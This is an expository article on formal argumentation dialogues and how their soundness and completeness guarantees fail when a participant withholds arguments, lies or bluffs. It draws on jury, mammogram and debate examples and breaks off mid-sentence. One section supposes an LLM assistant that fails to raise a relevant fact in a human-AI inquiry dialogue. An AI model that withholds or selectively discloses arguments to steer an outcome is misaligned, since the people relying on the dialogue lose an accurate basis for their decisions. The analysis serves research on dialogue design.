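# Formal dialogue guarantees when a participant withholds arguments or argues strategically

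## Arguments, dialogues and what counts as a correct outcome

Formal argumentation is a field between logic and artificial intelligence that studies how to draw conclusions from conflicting arguments. In a formal argumentation dialogue, two or more participants, human or software, exchange arguments and counterarguments under fixed rules until the rules determine which claims are accepted. For some of these systems, researchers have proved that the dialogue ends with the conclusion that the participants' combined knowledge supports. Such proofs assume that every participant is honest and puts forward everything relevant. A participant who withholds an argument or a premise violates the second assumption, even if they say nothing false.

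In *Mechanism Design for Argumentation-based Information-seeking and Inquiry*, Fan and Toni model what two jurors know in the film *Twelve Angry Men*. The jury must decide whether a boy is guilty of murder, and two witnesses have testified against him. Juror 8 has noticed that the second witness contradicts the first, and he holds that nobody should believe a witness with poor eyesight. Juror 9 knows that the second witness has poor eyesight. Together they can discredit both witnesses, and the law then requires an acquittal. If juror 9 never mentions the eyesight, the contradiction still discredits the first witness, but the second witness's testimony stands and the jurors convict, even though nobody has said anything false.

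### Arguments and defeat

An argument is a claim together with the beliefs that support it. Black and Hunter (2009), in *An Inquiry Dialogue System*, write it as a pair ⟨Φ, φ⟩, where φ is the claim and Φ is a consistent set of beliefs from which φ follows, with no unnecessary beliefs. One argument attacks another when its claim contradicts the other's claim or one of the intermediate steps leading to it. A successful attack is called a defeat, and success usually depends on strength. In Black and Hunter's system, every belief is numbered by how trusted it is, with 1 the most trusted, and an argument is as strong as its least trusted belief. The attacker defeats its target if it is at least as strong as the part it attacks.

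Some attacks need no comparison of strength. Prakken (2017), in *Argument*, gives the example of an economist who says that lower taxes raise productivity. Evidence that the economist has political ambitions, and so is unreliable about taxes, removes the reason for believing the statement without showing that it is false.

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) introduced the standard way to decide which arguments survive. It ignores the internal structure of arguments and considers only which arguments defeat which. An argumentation framework is a pair ⟨A, ⇀⟩, where A is a set of arguments and α ⇀ β means that α defeats β. (Dung wrote "attacks"; many later authors write "defeats".) A set S of arguments defends an argument α if, for every β that defeats α, some member of S defeats β. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends.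 The grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. In a finite framework, one can find it by applying F to the empty set, then to the result, and so on until the set stops changing.

Three arguments from the jury room form a chain:

- A: nobody has proved the boy guilty, so the jury should acquit.
- B: the second witness is believable, so the boy is guilty.
- C: the second witness has poor eyesight, so the second witness is not believable.

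Here C defeats B and B defeats A. The computation takes three steps:

1. F(∅) = {C}. The empty set defends only arguments that have no defeaters at all, and C is the only one.
2. F({C}) = {A, C}. C defeats B, which was the only defeater of A, so A comes in.
3. F({A, C}) = {A, C}. Nothing changes, and the grounded extension is {A, C}.

The jury acquits. Without C, the first step gives F(∅) = {B}, the second gives {B} again, and the jury convicts. A missing premise in classical logic can only remove conclusions, but a missing argument in an argumentation framework can also add them, as it does here, where B is accepted because no argument attacks it.

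The first witness adds a second branch of the same shape. D is the argument that the first witness is believable and the boy therefore guilty, and E is the argument that the second witness contradicts the first. When all five arguments are presented, the grounded extension is {A, C, E}. Without C it is {B, E}, because acquittal needs an answer to each witness. Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, use a graph of exactly this form as their first example and describe the computation as a labelling. Each round marks every argument without defeaters as undefeated and everything it defeats as defeated, then removes them all from the graph. The rounds repeat on what is left. If every remaining argument has a defeater, none of them is accepted.

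That last clause matters when arguments defeat each other. In a textbook example that Dung discusses, one argument concludes that Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and another that he was not because he was a Republican. Neither argument has a defender other than itself, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defines preferred extensions, which allow a reasoner to accept either argument. The grounded extension is more cautious, and every framework has exactly one.

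### Protocol, strategy and public record

The participants in a dialogue build the framework move by move, each drawing on private beliefs. A protocol determines which moves are allowed at each point, and a strategy determines which of those moves a participant makes. Black and Hunter point out that most earlier dialogue systems had a protocol but no strategy, so they could describe legal dialogues but not generate them.

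Their own system has three moves. A participant can open a dialogue or a sub-dialogue on some topic, assert an argument, or close. The dialogue ends when both participants close in succession. Asserting an argument puts its supporting beliefs into the speaker's "commitment store", which the other participant can see and use, so the two can construct arguments that neither could construct alone. Argument C in the jury room is an example, because it combines juror 8's rule about eyesight with juror 9's fact. The commitment stores together make up the public record, and the system computes the outcome from that record alone.

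Black and Hunter's medical example shows how much depends on strategy, though they warn that the medicine is only illustrative. One software agent holds a patient's record, which says that she has non-cyclical breast pain and is pregnant. A second agent, acting for a breast surgeon, holds two rules. Non-cyclical breast pain is a reason for a mammogram, with strength 3, and pregnancy is a reason against one, with strength 1. Lower numbers mean greater strength. The surgeon's agent opens a dialogue on whether the patient should have a mammogram and asks about the conditions of the first rule. The patient's agent asserts the pain and its type, which puts an argument for the mammogram on the record. At the eleventh move the surgeon's agent opens a sub-dialogue on the second rule, and at the twelfth the patient's agent asserts the pregnancy, a belief of strength 2. The resulting argument against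 the mammogram has strength 2, so it defeats the argument in favour, which has strength 3. The dialogue ends after seventeen moves without a recommendation for the mammogram.

The protocol allows a participant to close at any time. If the patient's agent had closed at the twelfth move, the surgeon's agent would have had nothing left to add, and the dialogue would have ended with an undefeated argument for the mammogram without either agent breaking the protocol.

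Black and Hunter rule this out by prescribing a strategy they call exhaustive. A participant asserts any permitted argument that it can construct from its own beliefs and the other's commitment store. If it has none, it opens a sub-dialogue on any permitted rule that it believes. It closes only when it has no such argument or rule. Anyone can check whether a participant has kept to the protocol, which refers only to public moves. But the strategy depends on private beliefs, so an observer who sees a participant close cannot tell whether it had more to say.

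### What the participants want

Whether we can expect a participant to follow an exhaustive strategy depends on the kind of dialogue. The usual classification comes from the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, who in 1995 sorted dialogues by their starting situation, their overall goal and the participants' individual aims.

An inquiry starts from general ignorance and aims at the growth of knowledge and agreement. Each participant wants to find a proof or destroy one, so it has no reason to withhold a counterargument, even to its own claim. Persuasion starts from a conflict of opinion, which, as Prakken writes in *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, each side tries to resolve by getting the others to adopt its view. Each side therefore has a reason to withhold arguments that help its opponents.

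Information-seeking dialogues lie in between. One participant lacks knowledge that another has, and the dialogue's goal is to spread it, but Walton and Krabbe list the participants' own aims as to "gain, show or hide knowledge". In Fan and Toni's model, the answerer can meet every requirement by giving all the arguments for the topic and none against it, which would count as withholding in an inquiry.

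Real participants may also have more than one aim. The typology printed in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance* has a column of side benefits, which for inquiry lists prestige, experience and raising funds. A researcher who joins an inquiry partly for the funds has some reason to leave out an awkward result.

### Pooled knowledge as the yardstick

The outcome of a dialogue, such as the jury's verdict, is usually judged against the participants' pooled knowledge, the union of everything they privately believe. An outcome is correct if a single reasoner with all of those beliefs would reach it. A correct outcome can still be false, because the pool includes any mistake that all the jurors share. Black and Hunter add that this standard suits participants of equal expertise. When a medical student discusses a diagnosis with a consultant, the better standard may be what the consultant would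 conclude without the student's beliefs.

An outcome can also be judged against the public record, which is a weaker standard and can give a different result. The jurors' conviction is correct by this standard, because the record contains an argument for guilt and no answer to it, but it is wrong given what they knew between them. Prakken defines a protocol's correctness against the participants' joint knowledge, but notes that it can also be defined against the theory they have built up in the dialogue so far.

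An example from Prakken shows how an ordinary exchange can end in a conclusion that the participants' joint knowledge does not support. Paul wants to persuade Olga of q. His full reasoning runs from r to p and from p to q, but he follows the common advice to keep arguments sparse so as to offer fewer targets, and says only "q since p". If Olga accepts whatever she cannot refute, she concedes. Yet she has a reason against r, so their joint knowledge does not justify q. In Prakken's version, Olga asks why p holds, Paul answers with r, she attacks it, and he retracts. This correct outcome depends on Olga asking the question and Paul answering it honestly.

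Black and Hunter accept that having participants share all their beliefs at the start is sometimes better than a dialogue, for instance in computer-supported learning, but give two reasons against it elsewhere. The first is privacy, since a patient's agent should not disclose the whole medical record to settle one question about imaging. The second is that the participants' beliefs may be too numerous to transmit. A dialogue is a directed search that brings out only what could bear on the topic. Juror 9, for instance, knows that the second witness is blond and that the first is poor, but the fourteen-move inquiry that Fan and Toni construct for the two jurors leaves both facts out. Because participants are supposed to leave most of what they know unsaid, an observer cannot tell from silence alone whether someone is withholding a relevant fact.

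### Strategic participants, human and artificial

Game theory describes how participants choose moves that serve their own ends. A strategy is dominant for a participant if it does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the others do. Formally, if uᵢ is the payoff of participant i, the strategy sᵢ\* is dominant if uᵢ(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) for every alternative sᵢ′ and every combination s₋ᵢ of the others' strategies.

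A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each participant, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Each strategy has to be best only against the others in the combination, which is a weaker condition than being best whatever the others do. A game can have several Nash equilibria.

Whether a strategy is dominant depends on the payoffs. Fan and Toni give each inquirer a payoff that drops with every relevant item it leaves out, so full disclosure is a dominant strategy. A juror who wants a conviction has a different payoff and may well do better by staying silent about the eyesight.

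The question has become practical because researchers now propose such dialogues between people and AI systems. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024), in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, argue that people and large language models (the systems that generate chatbots' text) should reason together through inquiry dialogues, so that decisions reflect human values. In their simplest example, a model acting as a personal assistant proposes a beach holiday in Dubai or Miami. The user prefers Miami, the assistant asks why, and the user cites Amnesty International on labour practices in Dubai. The assistant books Miami and can take the preference into account next time. If the assistant alone had known of the Amnesty finding and had not raised it, the dialogue would have contained no argument against Dubai.

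Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues observe that most formal work concerns persuasion, which they consider unsuitable for this purpose. For example, participants in a persuasion dialogue cannot attack their own arguments, whereas an inquirer should be free to. They also state that the correctness results depend on participants being honest and exhaustive in making the moves the protocol allows, which they call reasonable given the collaborative aims of inquiry. This condition is reasonable if the person and the model both have those aims. But Walton and Krabbe distinguished the goal of a dialogue from its participants' aims, and a designer who sets up an exchange as an inquiry fixes the goal without fixing those aims.

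## Soundness and completeness when both participants are honest

Black and Hunter prove their theorems for two kinds of inquiry dialogue. In an argument inquiry, the participants try to build arguments for a claim. In a warrant inquiry, they find out whether an argument for a claim survives its counterarguments. In both, two participants who follow the exhaustive strategy reach the same result as a single reasoner who holds all their beliefs, however those beliefs are divided between them. Other researchers had comparable proofs, but only for some divisions. One proof required that some participant could build each relevant argument alone, and another that both participants had the same rules.

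### Building an argument and testing it

The topic of an argument inquiry is a rule, for example that a patient with non-cyclical breast pain should have a mammogram. Opening the dialogue creates a query store containing the rule's conditions and conclusion. A participant may assert any new argument whose claim is in the query store, or open a nested argument inquiry on another rule whose conclusion is in the store. The two participants thus work backwards from a claim to the facts that support it.

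Let A(Ψ) be the set of all arguments that one can build from a set of beliefs Ψ, let CS₁ and CS₂ be the two commitment stores, and let QS be the query store. The outcome of the argument inquiry is the set

{⟨Φ, φ⟩ ∈ A(CS₁ ∪ CS₂) : φ ∈ QS}.

In one example, the first agent holds the rules a → b, b → c and c → d, and the second holds the facts a and b. Neither agent alone can build an argument for d. Together they find two, one starting from a and the other from b.

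The topic of a warrant inquiry is a claim, and the first argument anyone asserts for that claim becomes the root of a dialectical tree. The arguments that defeat an argument are placed directly below it. An argument is defeated if at least one argument directly below it is undefeated. Otherwise it is undefeated, so arguments at the ends of branches are always undefeated. If the root is undefeated in the tree built from the public record, it is the outcome of the dialogue. Otherwise the outcome is empty.

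This procedure comes from Defeasible Logic Programming, a formalism by García and Simari, and it limits what a branch may contain. For instance, an argument cannot appear twice in the same branch, and if an argument is only as strong as the one it defeats, any reply to it must be stronger. If the two arguments about Nixon are equally strong, the tree for the Quaker argument contains only that argument and the Republican argument below it, so the Quaker argument fails. The Republican argument fails in the same way, and the grounded extension also excludes both. Black and Hunter expect their system to work with Dung's definitions too, but leave the proof to future work.

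The protocol keeps a warrant inquiry on topic. Until the tree has a root, the participants may only assert arguments for the topic or open argument inquiries on rules that lead to it. After that, they may assert an argument only if it changes the tree, and may open an argument inquiry only on a rule whose conclusion contradicts something that follows from the public record.

### The four definitions

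Let Σ₁ and Σ₂ be the participants' private beliefs, so that Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂ is their pooled knowledge.

- An argument inquiry is sound if every argument in its outcome belongs to A(Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂).
- An argument inquiry is complete if, once it has ended, its outcome contains every argument in A(Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂) whose claim is in the query store.
- A warrant inquiry is sound if, whenever it ends with an argument as its outcome, that argument is undefeated in the tree for Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂.
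- A warrant inquiry is complete if, whenever it ends and its root argument is undefeated in the tree for Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂, the outcome is that argument.

Completeness of a warrant inquiry concerns only the root argument. Suppose two agents could build two arguments for a mammogram, one from non-cyclical pain and one from a lump, and they assert the one from pain first, which makes it the root. If one agent has a stronger belief that the pain is cyclical, the root argument fails and the outcome is empty, even if nothing defeats the argument from the lump.

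### Where the proofs use the exhaustive strategy

The exhaustive strategy limits participant 1 to arguments in A(Σ₁ ∪ CS₂), so it "will not make arguments up or deliberately deceive", as Black and Hunter put it. The strategy also prevents participant 1 from closing the dialogue while it still has such an argument to assert or a rule to open.

The soundness of an argument inquiry depends only on the ban on inventing beliefs. Both commitment stores start empty, and each assertion uses only beliefs that the speaker holds or that the other participant's store already contains (Lemma 1). The stores therefore never contain anything outside Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂ (Lemma 2). Adding beliefs to a set never removes an argument that could already be built from it (Lemma 3), so every argument in A(CS₁ ∪ CS₂) is also in A(Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂), as soundness requires.

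The completeness of an argument inquiry depends on the ban on closing early. By Lemma 4, neither participant has a permitted assertion or opening left when a dialogue ends. Take any argument that the pooled knowledge supports and whose claim is in the query store. There are two cases:

1. The argument is a single fact. Someone believes the fact and was free to assert it, so by Lemma 4 someone has asserted it. This is Lemma 5.
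2. The argument ends in a rule. Someone believes the rule and was free to open a nested dialogue on it, so by Lemma 4 someone has done so. This is Lemma 6. The rule's conditions are now in a query store, and the same reasoning applies to each of them until only facts remain. Once the conditions are on the record, whoever holds the rule can assert the whole argument, and therefore must.

Every such dialogue does end, because the participants have finitely many beliefs and may not repeat a move.

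For warrant inquiries, Black and Hunter show that the public record and the pooled knowledge yield the same tree. Lemmas 2 and 3 show that every branch in the record's tree is also in the pooled tree. Lemma 8 proves the converse by applying Lemma 4 at each step down a branch. If one participant can build the next counterargument alone, asserting it would change the tree, so the protocol permits the assertion and the participant cannot close the inquiry without making it. If the counterargument needs beliefs from both, the participant who holds its final rule must open an argument inquiry on that rule. Because argument inquiry is complete, the two then find the counterargument. Since the trees are equal, the root has the same status in both, which gives soundness and completeness.

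The soundness of a warrant inquiry depends on the ban on closing early, because a counterargument that nobody put on the record could change whether an argument is undefeated. An argument inquiry is sound without the ban, since anyone who can build an argument from some of the beliefs can also build it from all of them.

Black's doctoral thesis contains another strategy, under which the participants build only a pruned version of the tree and the dialogue is still sound and complete.

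### The mammogram dialogue in full

The patient's agent holds three facts: the breast pain, its non-cyclical type and the pregnancy. The surgeon's agent holds the pain rule, which counts in favour of a mammogram, and the pregnancy rule, which counts against one. Both agents follow the exhaustive strategy.

| Move | Agent | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surgeon's | Opens a warrant inquiry on "mammogram" | This is the question to settle |
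| 2 | Patient's | Closes the warrant inquiry | It has no argument or rule for a mammogram |
| 3 | Surgeon's | Opens an argument inquiry on the pain rule | The rule's conclusion is the topic |
| 4 | Patient's | Asserts the pain | The pain is in the query store |
| 5 | Surgeon's | Closes the argument inquiry | It still lacks the type of pain |
| 6 | Patient's | Asserts that the pain is non-cyclical | This is also in the query store |
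| 7 | Surgeon's | Asserts the argument for a mammogram | Both conditions are on the record |
| 8–9 | Both | Close the argument inquiry | Neither can add to it |
| 10 | Patient's | Closes the warrant inquiry | The pregnancy alone would not change the tree |
| 11 | Surgeon's | Opens an argument inquiry on the pregnancy rule | The rule's conclusion contradicts the argument on record |
| 12 | Patient's | Asserts the pregnancy | The pregnancy is now in the query store |
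| 13 | Surgeon's | Asserts the argument against a mammogram | The rule's condition is on the record |
| 14–15 | Both | Close the argument inquiry | Neither can add to it |
| 16–17 | Both | Close the warrant inquiry | Neither has a permitted move left |

At move 10 the patient's agent follows the strategy by closing, even though it knows about the pregnancy. It lacks the rule that makes pregnancy relevant, and the fact alone defeats nothing, so the protocol does not yet permit it to assert the pregnancy. A single close does not end the dialogue, so the surgeon's agent can introduce that rule at move 11. The protocol then permits the patient's agent to assert the pregnancy, and the strategy requires it to.

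The root of the tree is the argument for a mammogram. The stronger argument against a mammogram defeats it, and the root is too weak to defeat that argument in return. The argument against has nothing below it in the tree, so it is undefeated. The root is therefore defeated, and the outcome is empty.

The agents have disclosed all five beliefs by the end, so their pooled knowledge yields the same tree and the same verdict that the mammogram is not warranted. The empty outcome means only that the argument for a mammogram failed. To establish that the patient should not have one, the agents would need another warrant inquiry with that claim as its topic.

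Black and Hunter say that their setting is cooperative. They write that much work on argumentation was meant for adversarial domains such as law, whereas medicine inspired theirs. They describe cooperative agents as willing to see their own arguments defeated if this gives the group a better result. Because medicine is also safety-critical, they want the agents' beliefs, the protocol and the strategy to determine the outcome in advance. They add that in a competitive setting, one might instead want participants to be able to influence the outcome.

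They also find that their inquiry system and Prakken's persuasion system produce very similar dialogues. They attribute the difference between inquiry and persuasion to how participants choose among the permitted moves. The exhaustive strategy does not account for how a participant might manipulate the dialogue, for example "by holding back certain knowledge".

### Thorough strategies

In *Agent Strategies for ABA-based Information-seeking and Inquiry Dialogues*, Fan and Toni (2012) define the two bans separately. They use assumption-based argumentation, in which arguments derive claims from rules and assumptions, and one argument attacks another by deriving the contrary of one of its assumptions. Participants utter rules, assumptions and contraries one at a time. A truthful participant utters only those it believes. A thorough participant is truthful and never passes while the protocol allows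 it to make another truthful utterance. Once juror 8 has stated the rule that a witness with poor eyesight is not believable, a thorough juror 9 must mention the second witness's eyesight before passing.

If both participants are truthful but not thorough, the framework that the dialogue produces is part of their joint framework, but it may lack relevant parts. If both are also thorough, it contains everything in the joint framework that is relevant to the topic, so the topic is acceptable in the dialogue exactly when it is acceptable in the joint framework. This theorem holds for the grounded extension and for two less cautious standards of acceptance. It does not need the restriction to a root argument, because the participants examine every way of deriving the topic.

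Fan and Toni also consider focused dialogues, in which the participants disclose less because they examine only one way of proving or defending the topic. If a focused dialogue between thorough participants succeeds, the topic is acceptable in the joint framework. If it fails, the topic may still be acceptable. In their example, the topic follows from a and also from b, and b is a known fact. Participants who pursue only a find no proof. The root argument leaves the same gap in a warrant inquiry.

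One of Fan and Toni's results needs only one cooperative participant. If that participant utters every rule and assumption it can, the dialogue will contain every argument for the topic that the participant could build alone, whatever the other participant does. The result does not cover counterarguments. These strategies prescribe how participants should behave, but Fan and Toni did not add utility functions that give participants a reason to follow them until their later paper on mechanism design.

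### Arguments with unstated parts

The dialogues above use arguments that state every premise and rule. People usually leave some out, and logicians call an argument with missing parts an enthymeme. Xydis, Hampson and colleagues, in *Towards a sound and complete dialogue system for handling enthymemes*, show how this can make the apparent result of a dialogue differ from its logical result. Two participants discuss whether to publish information about Bob's affair. One opposes publication, arguing partly that Bob is no longer a public figure. The other objects that Bob is the UN envoy for the Middle East, but does not say that this makes him a public figure.

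In conversation this counts as a counterargument, and the objector seems to be winning. But being an envoy does not formally contradict anything in the first argument. In a framework that contains only what the two have stated, the objection defeats no argument, and the argument against publication is accepted. The system therefore lets a participant ask "so what?", and the objector can reply that Bob is therefore a public figure. With that reply added, the objection also defeats the argument in the framework.

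The general result, from 2021, concerns exhaustive dialogues between "honest and understanding" participants. Such a dialogue establishes its topic if and only if the topic is the claim of a justified argument in the framework that the contents of the moves produce. Xydis and colleagues define the two adjectives as follows:

- **Honest:** When the participant moves an enthymeme against one of the other's, it is part of a complete argument that the participant intends, and that argument defeats what the participant takes to be the other's complete argument. If the participant later supplies a missing part, the part does belong to the intended argument.
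- **Understanding:** The participant is right about which complete argument the other intended.

Honesty in this sense applies only to the arguments a participant puts forward, so someone who withholds a relevant argument can still satisfy the definition.

Later work removes the need for participants to understand each other from the start. *A Sound and Complete Dialogue System for Handling Misunderstandings* (Xydis, Hampson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which Alice says that she can eat at a restaurant because she has found a job. Bob objects that she owes money. Thinking he means bills due that day, she answers that she has made a deal with her creditors, but Bob meant a debt to Kate. The system's moves let Bob ask what Alice assumed and correct her, after which his objection stands and her claim fails. With these moves, the soundness and completeness result requires only that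 the dialogue is exhaustive and the participants are honest. The definitions of the moves also allow for "nefarious agents", who may target an argument that they know they cannot defeat, but the honesty condition excludes them from the result.

Xydis combines the two systems in a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022). The combined theorem covers the grounded extension and three other semantics. It also requires participants to be "sensible", meaning that they challenge the other's enthymemes and extend their own. Xydis, Moraru and Sklar (2024), in *Strategising in Dialogues Handling Forward Extension of Enthymemes*, provide a strategy that generates such dialogues without assuming anything about the other participant's intentions.

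### Private beliefs and the public record

In their enthymeme results, Xydis and colleagues also compare the outcome with "pooled knowledge", but they use the term for the contents of the moves exchanged so far. Black and Hunter compare the outcome with Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂, which includes beliefs that nobody has asserted.

Black and Hunter compute the outcome from the logical content of the record, so the outcome agrees with the record by definition. They still have to prove that the participants' private beliefs would give the same verdict. Xydis and colleagues instead compute the outcome from the pattern of moves (who challenged, answered or corrected whom) and prove that it agrees with the logical content of what the participants said. Black and Hunter point out that Prakken's soundness result for persuasion dialogues also compares an outcome based on the moves with the arguments exchanged in them.

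What counts as "exhaustive" depends on which arguments the condition covers. Black and Hunter's condition includes arguments that draw on private beliefs. Xydis and colleagues' 2022 paper explains the condition in terms of arguments that a participant can construct from the contents of moves already made. On that wording, a participant has no duty to state a premise that nobody has mentioned. A patient's agent that never disclosed the pregnancy could therefore satisfy the condition, and the verdict would be correct given the record but wrong given what the two agents believed.

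## What fails and what survives when a participant withholds

The exhaustive strategy in Black and Hunter's system gives an exact test for withholding. A participant withholds if a dialogue, nested or not, ends while the strategy still requires them to assert an argument or open a nested dialogue, even if they have said nothing false.

In the mammogram dialogue, an agent could withhold in four ways:

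- Omitting an argument: the surgeon's agent does not assert the argument against a mammogram at move 13, although the patient's agent has just confirmed the pregnancy.
- Omitting a premise: the patient's agent does not assert the pregnancy at move 12, so the surgeon's agent cannot complete its argument.
- Declining to open a nested dialogue: the surgeon's agent does not raise the pregnancy rule at move 11.
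- Closing early: once the argument for a mammogram is on the record, the patient's agent closes at every turn, whatever the surgeon's agent raises.

An agent that declines to open a nested dialogue can also prevent an honest partner from sharing relevant information. The protocol does not let the patient's agent assert the pregnancy until the surgeon's agent has opened a dialogue on the rule that makes it relevant. If the surgeon's agent instead closes at move 11, directly after the patient's agent closes at move 10, the inquiry ends with an undefeated argument for a mammogram. The pregnancy is missing from the record even though the patient's agent followed the exhaustive strategy throughout.

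If a dialogue allows incomplete arguments, participants can also put forward an argument but omit one of its premises. In Xydis and colleagues' example, the opponent of publication could say, without giving a reason, that the information about Bob's affair is private. The other participant can see that the reason is missing and ask for it, but has no such prompt to ask about a fact that nobody has hinted at.

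### Lying, bluffing, not knowing and delaying

In *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014) define kinds of dishonesty by what a speaker says, believes and intends. Let T(σ) mean that the speaker tells the hearer σ, B(σ) that the speaker believes σ, B′(σ) that the hearer believes σ, and I(…) that the speaker intends what is in the brackets.

- Withholding σ: ¬T(σ) ∧ B(σ) ∧ I(¬B′(σ))
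- Lying about σ: T(σ) ∧ B(¬σ) ∧ I(B′(σ))
- Bullshitting about σ: T(σ) ∧ ¬B(σ) ∧ ¬B(¬σ)

"Bullshit", a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, covers a participant who bluffs with an argument it has no grounds for. Caminada's *Truth, Lies and Bullshit* uses the example of a financial adviser to show how this differs from lying. An adviser who earns commission has a reason to mislead clients about particular products. An adviser who charges by the hour has no product to push, but has a reason to seem better informed than he is.

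A speaker can also combine withholding with a true statement. Suppose John wants to marry Mary and tells her that he has a permanent position at a company, but not that the company is almost bankrupt. He expects her to conclude, wrongly, that his income is stable. Sakama and colleagues, who give this example, call it a half-truth. Caminada calls it deception and, in *Truth, Lies and BS*, a two-page version of the paper, describes it as feeding someone "a carefully selected subset of arguments".

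Sakama and colleagues prove that anyone who lies about σ also withholds ¬σ, and that anyone who tells a half-truth to suggest δ withholds ¬δ. But a speaker can withhold without lying or telling a half-truth, as when a job applicant does not mention a criminal record.

Their definition of withholding requires that the speaker intend to keep the hearer from believing σ. That intention matters for judging the speaker, but Black and Hunter's theorems fail with or without it. If the patient's agent doesn't mention the pregnancy only because it wants to protect her privacy, the surgeon's agent reaches the same wrong conclusion as it would if the patient's agent meant to deceive it.

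A participant who does not know a fact cannot withhold it, but the fact is missing from the record either way. Caminada, who campaigned to raise awareness of oil depletion, describes meetings with officials who believed that proven reserves would last forty years. Almost none of them knew the counterargument that OPEC countries had inflated their reserve figures in the 1980s because their production quotas depended on those figures. When Caminada's group raised it, the officials generally kept to the consensus figure because they lacked the expertise to judge the argument.

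A participant may also close while it still has something to add, and add it later if the other keeps the dialogue going. The theorems still hold despite this delay, because their proofs depend only on what remains unsaid at the end. But delay can change the outcome of a warrant inquiry, in which the first argument for the topic becomes the root. Suppose one agent could argue for a mammogram from a lump, and the other has a weaker argument from pain. If the first agent waits until the second has asserted its argument, the inquiry tests only the argument from pain.

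### Argument inquiry: what the participants find is still sound

An argument inquiry remains sound when a participant withholds arguments, because the proof relies only on the rule that participants can't invent beliefs. Lying or bluffing would break this guarantee, because either could introduce a belief that neither participant holds.

Sakama and colleagues rank forms of dishonesty in a similar way. They advise agents never to lie or bullshit if withholding would achieve the same objective, because withholding introduces no statement that the speaker disbelieves. They suggest that an agent caught withholding can perhaps still be trusted not to lie, and give the example of a lawyer who presents only what favours the client but would not say anything untrue. This trust is enough for an argument inquiry to be sound.

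Completeness can fail when a participant withholds. In Black and Hunter's example with the rules a → b, b → c and c → d, the second agent holds the facts a and b, and the two agents together find two arguments for d. If the second agent omits b, they find only the argument that starts from a. If it omits both facts, they find neither argument. The first agent can also block both arguments by not opening a nested dialogue on b → c. The query store then contains only c and d, so the protocol does not let the second agent assert a or b.

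Withholding can remove arguments from the outcome but cannot add any, so failing to find an argument for d no longer shows that none exists.

### Warrant inquiry: a hidden counterargument

The soundness of a warrant inquiry fails if the patient's agent hides the pregnancy. The first eleven moves are the same as before, and at move 11 the surgeon's agent opens a nested dialogue on the pregnancy rule. The rest goes as follows:

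1. At move 12, the patient's agent closes the nested dialogue instead of asserting the pregnancy.
2. At move 13, the surgeon's agent also closes it. It has the rule but not the fact, and it may not open a dialogue on the same rule twice.
3. At moves 14 and 15, both agents close the warrant inquiry.

The tree built from the record contains only the argument for a mammogram, so that argument is undefeated and becomes the outcome of the dialogue. The tree built from the agents' pooled knowledge also contains the argument from pregnancy, which defeats the argument for a mammogram.

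A participant can do the same by hiding an objection to its own argument. In a more abstract example from Black and Hunter, both agents follow the exhaustive strategy, which requires them to attack their own arguments whenever they can. Agent 1 asserts an argument for b that rests on a, and agent 2 replies with an argument against a that rests on d. Agent 1 then asserts a stronger argument against b, and agent 2 defeats its own reply by asserting that d is false. The inquiry ends with b unwarranted. If agent 1 had withheld its argument against b, the only objection left would have been agent 2's reply, which agent 2 refutes, so the inquiry would have accepted the argument for b.

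### Warrant inquiry: a hidden defence

Completeness fails when a participant hides a reply to a counterargument. Suppose the patient's record also contains a recent negative pregnancy test, which her agent stores as a strength 1 belief that she is not pregnant. Black and Hunter allow a participant's beliefs to contradict each other, so the agent can also hold the older, strength 2 belief that she is pregnant.

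If both agents follow the exhaustive strategy, the first fifteen moves are the same as in the original dialogue. At move 16, the patient's agent asserts the test result, that the patient is not pregnant. This attacks the premise that she is pregnant in the argument against a mammogram. The premise has strength 2 and the test result has strength 1, so the test result defeats the argument. It would also do so at strength 2, but not at strength 3. Nothing defeats the test result, so the argument against a mammogram fails and the argument for one succeeds. The agents close at moves 17 and 18.

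If the patient's agent hides the test, that agent closes at move 16 and the surgeon's agent closes at move 17. The argument from pregnancy is then undefeated and the outcome is empty, although the agents' pooled knowledge supports a mammogram.

The patient's agent would have done less harm by hiding the pregnancy as well. The dialogue would have ended after fifteen moves with the argument for a mammogram, the correct outcome given the test. Disclosing more can therefore make the result worse, unless one discloses everything relevant.

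### Why a missing argument can reverse a verdict

Extra beliefs never make an argument impossible to build, but they can change which arguments are undefeated. A new belief may supply a successful counterargument, and another belief may then supply an argument that defeats that counterargument.

When someone withholds arguments, the tree built from the record is the pooled tree with some branches missing. The direction of the error depends on the level of the missing arguments. Let the root be level 0, its counterarguments level 1, the replies to them level 2, and so on. Removing an argument at an odd level can turn a defeated root into an undefeated one but never the reverse. Removing one at an even level below the root can only do the opposite, because the counterargument it attacked may now succeed. The pregnancy argument is at level 1 and the negative test is at level 2. A single belief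 can support arguments at both odd and even levels, so hiding it may help the root in one branch and hurt it in another.

In Caminada's example, Alex and Bob both think a fictional bank, Hortis, is close to bankruptcy because of its investments in mortgage-backed securities. Bob has also read that the finance minister promises to rescue it, but he knows its debts are too large for the state to cover. If Bob says nothing, Alex keeps the view Bob considers correct. If Bob passes on only the true report of the minister's promise, Alex concludes that the bank is safe. If Bob adds that the state cannot afford the rescue, Alex returns to the original view.

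### Arguments that the speaker does not accept

*Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games* (Sakama 2012) studies players who use false or inaccurate arguments to win. *Debate Games in Logic Programming* (Sakama 2013) gives each player a set of rules, some of which have conditions that hold by default. For example, one rule could be that a place was not dark if it had a light and nothing shows that the light was broken.

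In the courtroom example, the prosecutor argues that the suspect is guilty because he had a motive. The defence says there is no evidence, the prosecutor produces an eyewitness, and the defence objects that it was too dark for the testimony to be credible. The prosecutor answers that the witness saw the suspect by the light of the victim's apartment. But the prosecutor knows that this light was broken, so does not believe the place was lit.

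Sakama sorts claims by how they relate to the speaker's own beliefs:

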